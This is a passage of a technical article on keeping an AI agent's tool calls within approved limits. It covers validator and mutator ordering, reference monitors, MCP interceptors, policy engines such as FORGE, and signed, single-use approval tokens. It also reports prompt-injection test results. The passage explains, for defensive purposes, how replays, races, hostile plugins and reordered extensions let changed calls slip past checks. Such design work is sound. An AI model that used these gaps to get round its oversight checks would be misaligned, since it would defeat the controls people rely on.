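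Immutability is weak protection against hostile code in the harness's own process. A language's freeze feature protects particular records from ordinary changes, but not the rest of the program. Hostile code may be able to interfere with the steps that copy, check or send a request, or act without using the hooks at all. The tool could then receive a different payment while the frozen one stays intact.

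OpenClaw describes the permissions that limit which hooks a plugin can use as "not a sandbox" and advises users to install only plugins they trust. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) records a March advisory issued mainly to clarify this point. Pi warns that its extensions have the same operating-system permissions as Pi and can inspect credentials and session history. OpenClaw's parameter freeze is best understood as a rule for plugins that use the hook system as intended. Protecting against a hostile plugin requires running the check somewhere the plugin can't reach, with proof that the request is still the one the harness approved.

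### A frozen path to a file that can change

Even a perfect freeze covers only the request. In the earlier notation for races, it fixes the action a but not the state s, so somebody can still edit an approved payment script without changing its path.

OpenClaw tries to narrow this gap for shell commands on connected machines. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, an approval covers the exact request and, where possible, one specific local file. If the command runs a script through an interpreter and OpenClaw can't identify a single such file, it refuses to run the command based on an approval. It also stores a plan of the approved run and rejects later edits to the command, the working folder or the session.

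Refusing a command is reasonable when it is unclear which file it will use, though this will block some harmless commands. Freezing one file may still not be enough, because a payment script can load other files or look up Acme in an address book. OpenClaw can't simply freeze everything a call will touch, because it gives handlers only hints about which files some tools will use, and it warns that these hints may be incomplete or too broad.

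The exchange rate can still change even if the frozen call contains the account number instead of the supplier's name. If the payment tool does the conversion, a user might approve 90 euros when the rate is 1.10 and the cost is 99 dollars. If the rate rises to 1.12 a few minutes later, the unchanged request costs 100.80 dollars, which is over the limit.

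## Final-stage checks: checking last, next to the action

A check that runs at payment time would use the new exchange rate of 1.12 and refuse the 90-euro payment that the user approved at 1.10. Unlike a freeze, a final-stage check lets extensions change the request, because it runs after the last change.

If the mutators m₁ to mₙ run in order on a request x, the tool receives

y = mₙ(…m₂(m₁(x))…).

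An early check tests V(x), but a final-stage check tests V(y). The 95-euro invoice reaches it as 104.50 dollars, so it refuses the payment.

A final-stage check requires that no mutator run between the check and the action, which prevents ordering faults, and that no route to the action bypass the check, which prevents losses of coverage. A pipeline can easily meet one requirement and not the other. In Claude Code, a validator that runs after every PreToolUse handler would still run before PermissionRequest handlers, which can rewrite the arguments again. A validator placed directly before the payment tool would not check payments made by a script that contacts the bank itself.

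### The reference monitor

The classical form of this check is the reference monitor, which allows or denies every attempt to use a protected resource. The idea goes back to James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) cite that study in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* as a basis for FORGE, their monitor for AI agents.

One of the three classic requirements for a monitor is that it checks every access, which means there is no route around it. The other two, that it is tamper-proof and small enough to analyse fully, are harder to meet in an AI harness. A mod running in the harness's process can tamper with a check in that same process. A language model that judges each call may be in the right place, but nobody can analyse it fully.

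None of the three requirements mentions mutators, probably because a mutator can't run after a monitor that sits at the resource itself. Watson was able to break the system-call wrappers because they ran one step earlier.

### Kubernetes changes first and checks last

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has for years changed and checked objects in separate steps. Requests to create or change an object go to a central API server, which first verifies who is asking and whether they have permission. The server then calls extensions known as admission webhooks. Mutating webhooks run first, one at a time, and can change the object. Validating webhooks then run in parallel and can only accept or reject it. If they all accept, the server stores the object.

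To make a rule cover the final version, an administrator registers it as a validating webhook. The rule then runs after every mutating webhook, including any that other people install later, so nobody has to guess priority numbers.

A mutating webhook can still miss changes made by a later one. For example, a webhook that removes account numbers may finish before another adds an account number. Kubernetes therefore lets a mutating webhook opt in to being called again if a later one changes the object. Kubernetes doesn't guarantee exactly one extra call, so the webhook must be safe to repeat. The fee plugin doesn't meet this requirement. Docker Agent repeats its guards instead of its transforms.

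Kubernetes meets the second requirement less fully. The program that manages each machine can also start containers from files on that machine's disk. If such a container fails admission, the API server doesn't register it, but the container still runs. Administrators therefore have to protect those files separately.

### The proposed MCP standard

A proposal known as SEP-1763 would add interceptors to MCP, so that clients and servers could share validators and mutators through one interface. Degiorgio and Chan (2026), in *Interceptors for MCP*, a slide deck from the financial data company Bloomberg, give two orders:

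- A party sending data mutates it, validates it and sends it.
- A party receiving data validates it, mutates it and processes it.

Validators run in parallel and mutators run in sequence. In the MCP project's experimental Go implementation, mutators with lower priority numbers run first, and those with equal numbers run in alphabetical order (pkg.go.dev, *chain*, 2026). If the currency and fee plugins had equal numbers, the supplier would therefore receive 109.50 or 110.00 dollars depending on the plugins' names.

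*Updated SEP* (Degiorgio, 2026), a revision of the proposal, makes a crashed or timed-out interceptor block the message unless the interceptor's developer chooses otherwise. It also adds an audit mode, in which validators log violations without blocking anything. Validators run in parallel in both modes, so turning on enforcement can't move a validator behind another extension, as a similar switch did on DeepSeek Harness.

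The receiver's order raises a harder problem because its mutators run after its validators. Suppose the client and the server each have a validator for the 100-dollar limit, and the currency plugin runs on one of them.

| Where the conversion runs | Client's validator reads | Server's validator reads | Payment tool receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client | 104.50, and refuses | Nothing | Nothing |
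| Server | 95, and accepts | 95, and accepts | 104.50 |

In the second row, two correct validators both run and the payment still exceeds the limit. Arguments changed by the receiver's last mutator reach the tool unchecked, unless the tool has its own check. The Go package lists no validator after the mutators on incoming requests. Its result also puts a summary of the validation next to the final payload, so someone reading a log could easily assume that the validators had accepted that payload, when on an incoming request they accepted an earlier version.

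WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells login services, explains that the designers chose this order because validation protects the boundary between two parties. The receiver treats whatever arrives as untrusted until a validator has accepted it, and only then prepares it for internal use. This is sensible because a mutator has to parse the data it changes, and a malformed or hostile message could do damage during parsing. The receiver also chooses its own mutators and presumably knows what its tools need.

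That protects the receiver from the sender but not from the receiver's own extensions. WorkOS goes too far in calling a check "the last thing that happens before untrusted data becomes usable", because in its example a mutator prepares the arguments after the checks. This is harmless if the mutator preserves what the validators accepted, but a currency conversion changes it.

The Kubernetes API server is also a receiver but uses the opposite order. It protects the boundary by identifying the sender and checking permissions, then validates the object after all the webhooks have changed it. An MCP server could get both benefits by validating, mutating and validating again. Since validators run in parallel, the second round would add only as much time as the slowest validator takes.

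Developers could probably build this already. The Go package lets a caller run selected interceptors by name, so a server could run its limit validator again at the end. Degiorgio's revision turns chain execution from a protocol method into a convenience that software libraries provide. Developers are then free to add a last check, but the actual order of interceptors depends on the library or on the developer's own code.

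SEP-1763 dates from November 2025 and was still a draft in the latest of these accounts. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter*, from April 21, 2026, gives no target date, and a later copy still lists an accepted proposal as a goal. MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design record from a team that builds an MCP proxy, says the original issue closed on April 22 and its replacement was still open on May 1. WorkOS still described the original issue as open in mid-July, but it also described features that Degiorgio's revision had dropped, so it may have been working from the older text.

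The order matters more because of the role MCP's maintainers intend for interceptors. The Model Context Protocol page about its security group calls them "the primary enforcement point for runtime security decisions". A server operator who relied on that description might not think to add a check after the last mutator.

### Deciding at the tool boundary

Two designs from early 2026 decide whether to allow a tool call immediately before the tool runs. The simpler one, from *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), gives each agent a "passport", a signed record of what it may do and up to what limits. A hook sends every tool call to a policy engine, which refuses the call if the passport is inactive, the action isn't listed, no policy covers it, or the call breaks any rule. The decision doesn't involve a language model.

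One of Uchibeke's sample policies, for refunds, checks both the currency and the amount. If it supported only dollars, it would refuse 95 euros without waiting for a conversion, but it could miss a 5-dollar fee added by a plugin. Uchibeke connects the engine to Claude Code through PreToolUse and to OpenClaw through its hook before tool calls, and at both hooks a handler reads the arguments that the model wrote. The engine could accept 97 dollars while another handler raised the payment to 102, so its check at the tool boundary isn't the final stage.

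Uchibeke also acknowledges that the design depends on the framework calling the hook, which OpenClaw's skill commands could once skip.

FORGE wraps the functions through which several agent frameworks start tools. It also keeps a graph of events, which records the messages, tool calls and results that could have influenced each later event. Policies are written as logical rules. In one example, a is an action that FORGE is about to allow or block:

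deny(a) if external(a) and tainted(a) and secret(a).

FORGE blocks an email to an outside address if the email depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event, so taint carries through any number of steps. A similar rule could block a payment whose account number came from an unknown sender's email.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a forbidden action never runs if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and gives the policy accurate facts. They don't list a ban on later changes as a condition, and FORGE can itself alter an allowed web request, for example by adding a login credential. A fixed addition like that probably wouldn't invalidate most checks, but it still changes the request after the check.

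### What the check costs

The two designs report very different decision times.

| Design and setting | Median time per decision | What the time includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uchibeke, cloud service | 53 ms | Passport lookup, policy, signature and web overhead, but not the client's network trip |
| Uchibeke, on the local machine | 174 ms | Policy evaluation and the overhead of a separate Python process |
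| FORGE, measured at the monitor | 0.19 ms | Policy evaluation, queueing and updating the event graph |
| FORGE, measured from the agent | 0.72 ms | The same, plus communication with the monitor |

These figures don't show that FORGE's rules are faster to evaluate. In Uchibeke's cloud service, evaluating the policy takes only about 15 of the 53 ms. The local version avoids the network but is still slower than the cloud version because of how it starts the check.

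For an agent that makes 100 tool calls, the decisions would add about 5.3 seconds with the cloud service, 17.4 seconds with the local version and less than 0.1 seconds with FORGE. Either design is fast enough for payments. An agent that reads hundreds of small files might be noticeably slower with the local version.

Refusing an action can add more time and expense than deciding whether to allow it, because the model has to respond again after a refusal. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that must get a supervisor's approval before looking up drug labels. The agents often tried a lookup without approval, were refused, asked for approval and tried again. With FORGE, the average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4 and cost 7.1 cents instead of 5.9. The agents made 40 unauthorized lookups in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and every run still reached the right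 answer.

### How well the two designs worked

Uchibeke tested the passport system in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorized transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under the strictest policy.

The contrast is less informative than it looks. Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as granting no capabilities and having a limit of zero dollars, and a policy that forbids every transfer will stop every unauthorized one. Elsewhere the paper says the policy allowed transfers to approved recipients within set limits, which is hard to reconcile with this description. Uchibeke, who founded the company that makes the system, doesn't report how many legitimate payments it let through.

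The contest does provide evidence about coverage. The engine made 1,911 decisions under the strictest policy, and no one got a transfer past it by persuading the model. The engine also refused calls with missing or malformed fields, unlike the hook in Shaw's test that never sent large integers to its decision service.

Palumbo and colleagues ran both attacks and ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. All four setups below also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, as a simple defence against hidden instructions.

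| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model picks the allowed tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, blocking important actions after any untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, checking where each argument came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Checking individual arguments is clearly better than the blanket rule, since it nearly doubles the completed tasks for about the same security. But it still loses about a quarter of the tasks that the agent completed without it. Choosing the tools in advance, much earlier in the pipeline, prevented most of the attacks and lost only about half as many tasks. The extra security from checking arguments may well be worth the additional lost tasks for a payment agent, but probably not for an agent that books meeting rooms.

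The benchmark counts some attempted attacks as successes even if FORGE blocks them. Without those, the last row's success rate falls to 0.2%. The remaining successes came through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this setup, rather than through tool calls.

A late refusal can also help an agent complete its task. In simulated airline customer service, the average success rate of three newer models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with FORGE, which gives the agent a reason when it blocks an action. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

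### Claude Code's permission rules

In Claude Code, a handler's "if" field limits which calls trigger it, for instance to shell commands that delete files. Anthropic warns that this filter is "best-effort" and recommends the permission system for a hard allow or deny. If the filter misses a call it should match, the check doesn't run on that call.

The field that selects tools by name can fail in the same way. A pattern containing only an MCP server's name matches none of that server's tools, so a payment validator with that pattern would never run.

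Permission rules are closer to a final-stage check because Claude Code applies them to the arguments the handlers returned. They also cover at least one route that the hook doesn't. When a user mentions a file with an @ sign, Claude Code normally inserts its contents without a tool call, so no PreToolUse handler runs. A rule that denies reading the file still blocks the insertion. Anthropic notes that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules.

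Since permission rules can't express "more than 100", the payment limit still has to be in a handler or in the payment service.

### What a late check can't see

A payment call may contain only an amount and an account number by the time it reaches the tool. A check on the call alone can't determine whether the model copied the account number from the approved supplier list or from an instruction hidden in an email. An earlier redactor may also have removed details that a fraud check needs.

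FORGE's event graph is one way to give a late check this context. The graph has to overestimate dependencies, because nobody can tell exactly which earlier message influenced a model's output. FORGE treats each response as depending on everything in the model's input, so one untrusted email can taint all the later work. That helps explain why so few tasks finished under the blanket rule.

The record can also be incomplete. If one step starts several tasks at once, FORGE may have to decide before all their messages are in the graph. This could bring back a race inside the defence, though Palumbo and colleagues list it as a limitation and don't report observing it.

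However, a late check doesn't have to repeat all the earlier work. In another test, FORGE stopped a coding agent from publishing its changes until a code scan and a scan for passwords had covered every recent edit. The slow scans ran earlier, and the final step only confirmed that nothing had changed since, much like the monitor that checks for page changes before a browser agent clicks.

A late check also never runs on requests that an earlier step rejected. This is harmless for the payment, but a company that used the final check's log to look for attacks would miss the ones its other defences had stopped. The earlier steps therefore need their own logs.

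According to WorkOS, some people in the MCP discussion would rather act much earlier, by hiding restricted tools from the model, because hidden instructions can't persuade it to call a tool it doesn't know about. That works for a tool an agent should never use, but it can't enforce a payment limit, because payments of 80 dollars and 104.50 dollars use the same tool and the amount appears only in the call.

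The most serious gap is inside the tool. Suppose a call for 98 dollars passes the check and the payment tool then adds a 3-dollar bank charge. No check at the tool boundary covers the resulting total of 101 dollars. Starting a script creates a larger version of the same problem, even with a check just before the tool, like the one Xia and colleagues tested.

FORGE covers part of this gap by also intercepting web requests from two common Python libraries, so it can check requests a tool makes while running. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that code can still use other network channels. A sandbox could block those channels, but as Uchibeke points out, it can't enforce a spending limit on a connection it allows.

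The two work better together. If a sandbox lets the agent's programs reach the bank only through the company's payment service, and the service enforces the limit on the total as it moves the money, the check also covers the bank charge and the script. But the service may receive only the amount and the account. To check whether the user approved this particular payment, it needs verifiable evidence from the harness.

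## Binding a decision to one exact call with hashes and signatures

A payment service can rely on a user's approval only if it can tell which payment the user approved. Binding a decision to one call means the decision authorizes a later call only if the two calls match when the tool is about to run. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026), a study of human approval in agent products, adds that the comparison must come after every step that could change the call, and that the decision must still be valid for the current person, task and scope.

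Freezing a request gives similar protection inside one process, but that protection ends when the harness sends the request to another program. The harness can send a bound approval with the request, so the payment service can check that the two match without trusting every extension that handled the request.

### One way of writing a payment

Take an 80-euro invoice from Acme, which the currency plugin converts to 88 dollars. Two programs might write the resulting call like this:

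```
{"tool": "pay", "amount": 88.00, "currency": "USD", "account": "04417"}
{"account":"04417","currency":"USD","amount":88,"tool":"pay"}
```

Both lines ask for the same payment, but a program that compares them character by character finds a mismatch. It first has to put both into canonical form. RFC 8785 is a published scheme for doing this with JSON, the text format in which most tool calls travel. It removes the spaces between items, sorts the fields by name and gives each number a single spelling, so both lines become

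```
{"account":"04417","amount":88,"currency":"USD","tool":"pay"}
```

RFC 8785 does not change text fields, so "USD" and "usd" stay different, as do "Acme" and "Acme Ltd". The account number keeps its leading zero because it is text in the call. Integers above 2⁵³ should also be text, since the scheme uses JavaScript's number format, which can't represent all of them exactly. Shaw's hook failed on integers of about this size.

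Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a more ambitious canonical form, which is meant to remove differences in wording as well as layout. Faramesh is a system that decides whether an agent's proposed action may run. It processes each proposal in three steps:

1. It extracts the parts that affect execution and discards the rest, such as the model's explanation.
2. It fills in default values, replaces terms with a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in order.
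3. It writes out the result in a fixed way and computes a hash of it.

The canonical form records who is acting, the system and resource affected, the operation, its parameters, the context and how far any damage could spread. Fatmi sets four rules: each action has exactly one canonical form, the conversion is deterministic, proposals with the same effects get the same form, and every decision and execution refers to that form's hash.

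The rule about equal effects is the hardest to satisfy. Fatmi's simplest example is a refund whose arguments arrive in a different order, which the system can handle by sorting them. Another example treats "prod" and "production" as the same place, which requires a list of aliases. A missing alias only leads to a second request for approval, but a wrong one is dangerous. If the list equates Acme with Acme Ltd and they are separate companies, an approval to pay one also covers the other. For payments, a short alias list and account numbers seem safer than an elaborate canonical form.

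In one of Fatmi's examples, three versions of an email request produce the same hash, although one has an extra space at the end of the message. The extra space is harmless in an email, but whenever conversion to canonical form discards a difference, the tool has to run the canonical version, because running the original would restore something the decision didn't cover.

Fatmi reports that 10,000 conversions in one test all gave the same hash. This shows that the conversion is consistent, but not that it distinguishes between different payments, since a faulty converter that gave every payment the same hash would also have passed. Fatmi also reports that a full decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds.

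### Hashes, keyed codes and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 hexadecimal characters, and no publicly known method can find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash in practice. The harness can therefore store the hash of the approved payment and compare it with the hash of the payment about to run.

Anyone can compute a hash without a secret, so if the approved hash travels with the call, a plugin that changes 88 to 880 can also replace the hash with a new one. A plain hash is enough only when the program checking the call gets the approved hash by a separate, trusted route, as with a pinned plugin version.

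HMAC, a keyed code, mixes a secret key into the hash. For a key k and a canonical payment c, the harness computes

t = HMAC(k, c)

and sends t along with the payment. The payment service has the same key, recomputes the code from the payment it received and refuses if the two differ. With SHA-256, a random guess at the code has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right.

A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that creates signatures and a public key that can only check them.

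| Method | Who can create a valid value | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain hash | Anyone | Anyone with a trusted copy of the hash |
| HMAC | Anyone with the shared key | Anyone with the shared key |
| Digital signature | Only the holder of the private key | Anyone with the public key |

HMAC is fast and simple, and it works well if one company runs both the harness and the payment service. But both sides share the same key, so the service can create approvals as well as check them, and an HMAC can't prove which side made an approval in a dispute. A digital signature can prove this, as long as the private key stays secret.

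### Expiry and single use

An approval stays valid after its first use unless something prevents its reuse. In a replay, someone resends the signed payment of 88 dollars, every byte matches, and the company pays 176 dollars in total.

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for a checkpoint between agents and MCP servers, combines HMAC with protection against replays. Each message carries a timestamp and a nonce, which is a value the sender uses only once. The sender computes an HMAC-SHA256 code over the message, the nonce, the timestamp and an optional sender name, using a key of at least 32 bytes. The receiver then works through these steps:

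1. It refuses the message if it can't read the timestamp.
2. It refuses a message that is too old, by default more than five minutes.
3. It refuses a nonce it has already seen in that period.
4. It recomputes the code and refuses the message if the code is wrong.
5. It records the nonce and accepts the message.

In Microsoft's worked example, the receiver accepts a message once and rejects an immediate second copy as a duplicate.

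The timestamp and the nonce depend on each other. Without an expiry, the receiver would have to store every nonce forever. The five-minute limit lets it delete a nonce once the message has expired, because the timestamp check would reject any later copy. Recording the nonce last is sensible because a forged message then can't use up the nonce of a genuine one.

By default the receiver remembers 10,000 nonces, a limit that a server handling more than about 33 messages a second would exceed within five minutes. Microsoft recommends a clean-up when that happens, but the draft doesn't specify what to do if no nonce is old enough to delete. Refusing new messages would fit the fail-closed rule in the rest of the specification. The draft also requires a separator between the signed fields, but the formula beneath that requirement omits it. Without a separator, "12" followed by "3" gives the same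 text as "1" followed by "23", so implementers should follow the wording rather than the formula.

Checking a nonce and then recording it can itself become a check-then-use race. If two copies of a message arrive together, both could pass the check before the receiver records the nonce. The receiver has to check and record the nonce in one indivisible step. Faramesh does this for its decisions, and when Fatmi sent it a million duplicate requests through 64 parallel workers, none led to a second execution.

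Faramesh detects repeats by the action's hash instead of a nonce. Two genuine payments of 88 dollars to Acme have the same hash, so Faramesh would block the second unless its policy allowed repeats. A nonce identifies a message, not a payment, so an agent that retries with a new message gets a new nonce and may pay twice. Including an invoice number in the call would solve both problems, because only a second payment for the same invoice would count as a duplicate.

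Expiry also limits the time in which conditions can change after a call is approved. Fatmi gives each permit an optional validity period, requires a new decision after it ends, and argues that this avoids ambiguity between check and use. Expiry makes such changes less likely but doesn't rule them out. If somebody edits the address book once a minute on average, the chance of at least one edit in five minutes is 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99.3%. A five-minute permit should therefore contain the account number, not just the name "Acme".

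### Signing after the last permitted change

Binding can cause a legitimate call to be refused if the harness signs it before a plugin changes it. Suppose the harness signs the 80-euro invoice and the currency plugin then converts it to dollars. The payment service receives 88 dollars with a signature for 80 euros, finds a mismatch and refuses the payment, even though it was within the limit and the plugin worked as intended.

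Moving the signature to the end fixes this payment. But the limit check has to move as well, as the 95-euro invoice shows:

| Order of steps | 80-euro invoice | 95-euro invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check, sign, convert | Refused, because the signature doesn't match | Refused, because the signature doesn't match |
| Check, convert, sign | Pays 88 dollars | Pays 104.50 dollars with a valid signature |
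| Convert, check, sign | Pays 88 dollars | Refused, because the amount is over the limit |

The first order is safe but useless for foreign invoices. The second is the worst, because the payment service receives proof that a payment is unaltered even though nobody properly checked it. Only the third handles both invoices correctly, so the last permitted change has to come first, then the check, then the signature.

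The last change to a call's arguments can be easy to miss. In Microsoft's draft, one type of server removes any argument that the tool's schema doesn't list. Suppose a call includes "test_only: true" and the payment tool has no such option. If the server verifies the signature before removing the argument, the tool makes a real payment when the approver thought the call was a test. The server should compare the arguments that will reach the tool with the approved ones, or refuse calls with unknown arguments.

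If the payment tool converts the currency itself, the conversion happens after any signature the harness can make. In that case, the approval can include a ceiling, such as "90 euros, at most 100 dollars", so that the tool refuses the payment if the exchange rate has risen too far. Kumar allows an approval to cover a range like this, provided the approver can see how broad it is and the decision still limits every later effect.

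### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed this exact call (origin) and that nobody has changed it since (integrity). It doesn't make the payment safe, because a signed payment to a fraudster passes the same test as a signed payment to Acme.

A signature doesn't show that anyone made a decision unless the signed record includes that decision. A harness that signs every outgoing message will also sign the unapproved ones. Microsoft's envelope identifies a message and perhaps its sender, but has no field for an approval.

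Faramesh comes closer because it issues a signed permit after a decision, and the permit records the policy version and a hash of the system state used for that decision. If an administrator tightens the policy after the permit is issued, the permit no longer matches. Fatmi reports that none of 50,000 attempts to use outdated permits succeeded. When a human approves a request, the system adds the approval to its state and evaluates the action again before it can run, so a stricter rule introduced while the request was waiting still applies.

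Fatmi also reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, where coverage is the share of attempts that either had a valid permit or didn't execute. Taken literally, this means seven in 10,000 attempts executed without a valid permit, although every attempted bypass in the paper's list failed. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, so the measure may have counted some refused requests as executions.

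Fatmi also doesn't promise that policies are correct, that an action is what the agent meant, or that the people in charge are honest. Any binding has these limits. If the finance department sets the limit to 10,000 dollars by mistake, the system will still bind and execute a payment of 9,000 dollars.

### Agenra's exact-call theorem

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) proves a binding property. Agenra lets application developers write rules for an agent's tool calls and enforces them with a core written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In the paper's main example, the agent may send Alice the public part of a private report only once, and only after a reviewer approves that exact message.

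Agenra stores each tool result as a value that can't change and gives it an identifier. A permit lists the operation and each argument with its identifier. The paper calls this list a signature, but it involves no cryptography. Agenra's core compares the fields directly, which works because permits and calls stay within one system.

Let Π be the set of permits that reviewers have issued and U the set of permits already used. A protected call c can go ahead only if the other rules allow it and

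there is a permit p in Π \ U with sig(p) = sig(c),

where Π \ U means the permits issued but not yet used. Agenra moves p into U before it starts the tool.

The theorem states that every protected call that runs has passed the other rules and used up a matching permit, which a reviewer issued earlier in the same task. No permit can start more than one call, even if the tool fails. The proof goes through each thing that can happen to a permit. Issuing only adds new permits, only an allowed call can use one, and no later step makes a used permit available again.

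The result depends on five assumptions, most of which correspond to failures discussed earlier:

| Assumption | Problem it excludes |
| --- | --- |
| Only a trusted process issues permits | Forged approvals |
| Stored values never change | Changes after approval |
| Every protected call goes through Agenra | Loss of coverage |
| Agenra handles one step at a time | Races between calls |
| The call and permit match exactly | An approval that covers a similar call |

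The theorem therefore shows that the binding works if the rest of the system is sound, which lets a developer concentrate on the assumptions rather than the permit logic. But the OpenClaw and DeepSeek Harness cases came from missed calls and badly ordered plugins, which the theorem assumes don't occur.

The second assumption is especially fragile in a harness with extensions. Shivakumar and colleagues protect the boundary around Agenra with ordinary Python objects, which don't isolate it from other Python code in the same process. A malicious plugin in that process could break the assumptions without contradicting the proof. The proof also doesn't cover the Python code that translates policies and starts tools, so that code has to be correct too.

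Agenra's matching is stricter than a comparison of contents. If the agent produces an identical summary again, the new copy has a new identifier and needs a new approval. This takes more of the reviewer's time, but an approval for text from a trusted source does not apply to identical text from an untrusted one.

A permit stays used even if the tool fails, which suits payments. If the connection to the bank drops after the harness sends a request to pay 88 dollars, the harness can't determine whether the money moved. Requiring a new approval gives someone a chance to check the bank account before paying again.

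An approval doesn't override Agenra's other rules. If a reviewer approves sending the raw private report, the rule against sending confidential text still blocks it. Shivakumar and colleagues tested five behaviours, including a reused approval and an attempt to send the raw report, under three policies and on two versions of the checker. In all 30 runs, the effects and the use of permits matched the policy.

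### What an approval record should contain

Kumar lists the minimum that an approval record should hold, shown here with invented details for the payment:

| What the record holds | In the payment example |
| --- | --- |
| The tool and every argument that matters | Pay 88 dollars for invoice 2041 |
| The target and the kind of side effect | Account 04417, and money leaves the company |
| Who started the action, and in which task or session | An employee's agent, in Tuesday's invoice run |
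| Who approved it, and the policy or issuer that interpreted the request | The finance manager, under the 100-dollar rule |
| A nonce, the creation time, the expiry and whether the approval has been used | Issued at 10:00, valid until 10:05, not yet used |
| A hash of the full description shown to the approver | A hash of everything the manager saw |

The last field protects against a misleading approval screen. Kumar requires the screen to display the same record that the harness later compares, not a shortened version that other code prepared. For a shell command, the record must also include settings that can change what the command does, such as the environment variables that OpenClaw's approvals once omitted.

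Just before the action, the harness checks that the approval exists and is still valid, compares the complete current call with the record, and applies the current policy to the call. It then marks the approval as used in the same indivisible step that releases the action, and logs both versions. Comparing only identifiers isn't enough, because the arguments behind them may change. In Kumar's tests, some released agent products let an approval authorize a different operation, while one rejected the mismatch.

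### A test of signed approval tokens

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft, measures how much a token of this kind helps in Claude Code. The token is an HMAC over seven fields: the person who approved, the agent, the session, the tool, a hash of the arguments, the approved scope and an expiry time. If a call has no matching valid token, a hook denies it.

Wang had Claude Code perform harmless tasks in environments built to expose mismatches between what the user had approved and what happened. Each type of mismatch had 19 or 20 valid runs. Wang then applied the token's rules to the recorded calls, so the before and after figures come from the same runs.

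| Mismatch | Runs | Without the token | With the token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent used another agent's approval | 19 | 94.7% | 0% |
| One session used another session's approval | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| An approved command reached something outside its scope | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| An approved command did more than its arguments described | 20 | 45% | 40% |

The first two results are unlikely to be chance. For agents, the outcome changed in 18 runs, always from a mismatch to a block. If the token had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 × 0.5¹⁸, or about eight in a million. For arguments, only one run changed, which is no evidence of a general effect. In that run, the command differed from the text the user had approved.

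Wang also ran the hook live in three new sessions for each of the first two mismatches. It blocked all six, but none of those sessions went on to complete its task. Wang did not test whether the token would allow a legitimate handover between agents or sessions, so the zeros show only that it refuses what it should refuse.

The session result is also limited because Wang had to compare the live session with an invented earlier one, as Claude Code's saved permission rules don't record a session. The 100% baseline also depends on what the user meant the approval to cover. Wang assumes that an approval covers one session unless the settings extend it, but Anthropic documents that "don't ask again" for a shell command lasts across sessions. A user who chose that option might want the approval to be reused and find the token a nuisance.

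All the figures come from one harness, one model and environments that Wang designed, and information from earlier sessions leaked into later ones. They are best read as evidence about which mismatches a token can detect, not about how often those mismatches occur in ordinary work.

### Matching calls with different effects

The token made so little difference to scope and arguments because the agent issued the same command the user had approved, so the recorded fields matched. The command then did something its text didn't mention, which comparing the fields could not detect.

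Wang describes this by separating a call c from the state σ of the machine it runs on. The effects are E(c, σ). A token can confirm that c is the approved call, but the damage also depends on σ. Similarly, the call for the 98-dollar payment matches the approval byte for byte, but the company pays 101 dollars because the bank adds a 3-dollar charge.

Wang points out that recording the state of the machine at approval, and stopping if it has changed by the time the command runs, wouldn't have caught any of the measured cases. Whatever caused the extra effect was there before the approval, so the state was the same at both times.

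Wang says those cases need a check of the command's effects at approval time. Before asking the user, the harness would work out what the command would do on this machine, and refuse the approval if that went beyond what the command's text suggests. It could analyse the scripts involved, run them in a test environment or ask a model to judge. Wang didn't build or test any of this. Analysing programs is difficult, as Bishop and Dilger found with file races, and a model's judgement would bring back the uncertainty that a cryptographic check was meant to avoid.

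A limit inside the payment service makes it unnecessary to predict effects. Operating-system controls do the same for files and network connections. But each control must operate where the effect occurs, and someone has to write a rule for that effect.

Agenra has a similar limit, because its rules apply to the effects that a developer declares for each tool. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch-deletion tool with fewer effects than it had, Agenra allowed an undeclared deletion. The permit would still match in such a case, because the error is in the tool's description.

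### Who holds the key

An extension that can reach the signing key can change a payment and sign the new version. The payment service will find a correct signature and won't detect the change. The security of the scheme therefore depends on where the key is kept.

| Where the signing key is | Which extensions could sign their own changes |
| --- | --- |
| In the harness's memory | Code in the same process, such as a Claude Code mod |
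| In a file the user's account can read | Also scripts that run under that account, such as command handlers |
| In a service under a separate account | None directly, but some may be able to ask the service to sign |
| On the approver's own device | None, if the device shows the full payment and the approver reads it |

Wang's prototype doesn't send the agent the key in the messages that create and check tokens. But the agent's user account can read the key where it is stored, so Wang claims only that the normal exchange of messages doesn't reveal it. For real use, Wang recommends a separate account, a dedicated secrets system or a hardware key. Wang hasn't tested how well the prototype's key would withstand an attack.

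If the key is moved to a separate service, that service must verify for itself that the payment is within the limit or that the right person approved it. If it signs whatever it receives, a plugin could submit its altered payment and get a genuine signature without ever seeing the key. The part of Wang's prototype that handles live approvals doesn't make this check yet, because it assumes that the user has already agreed.

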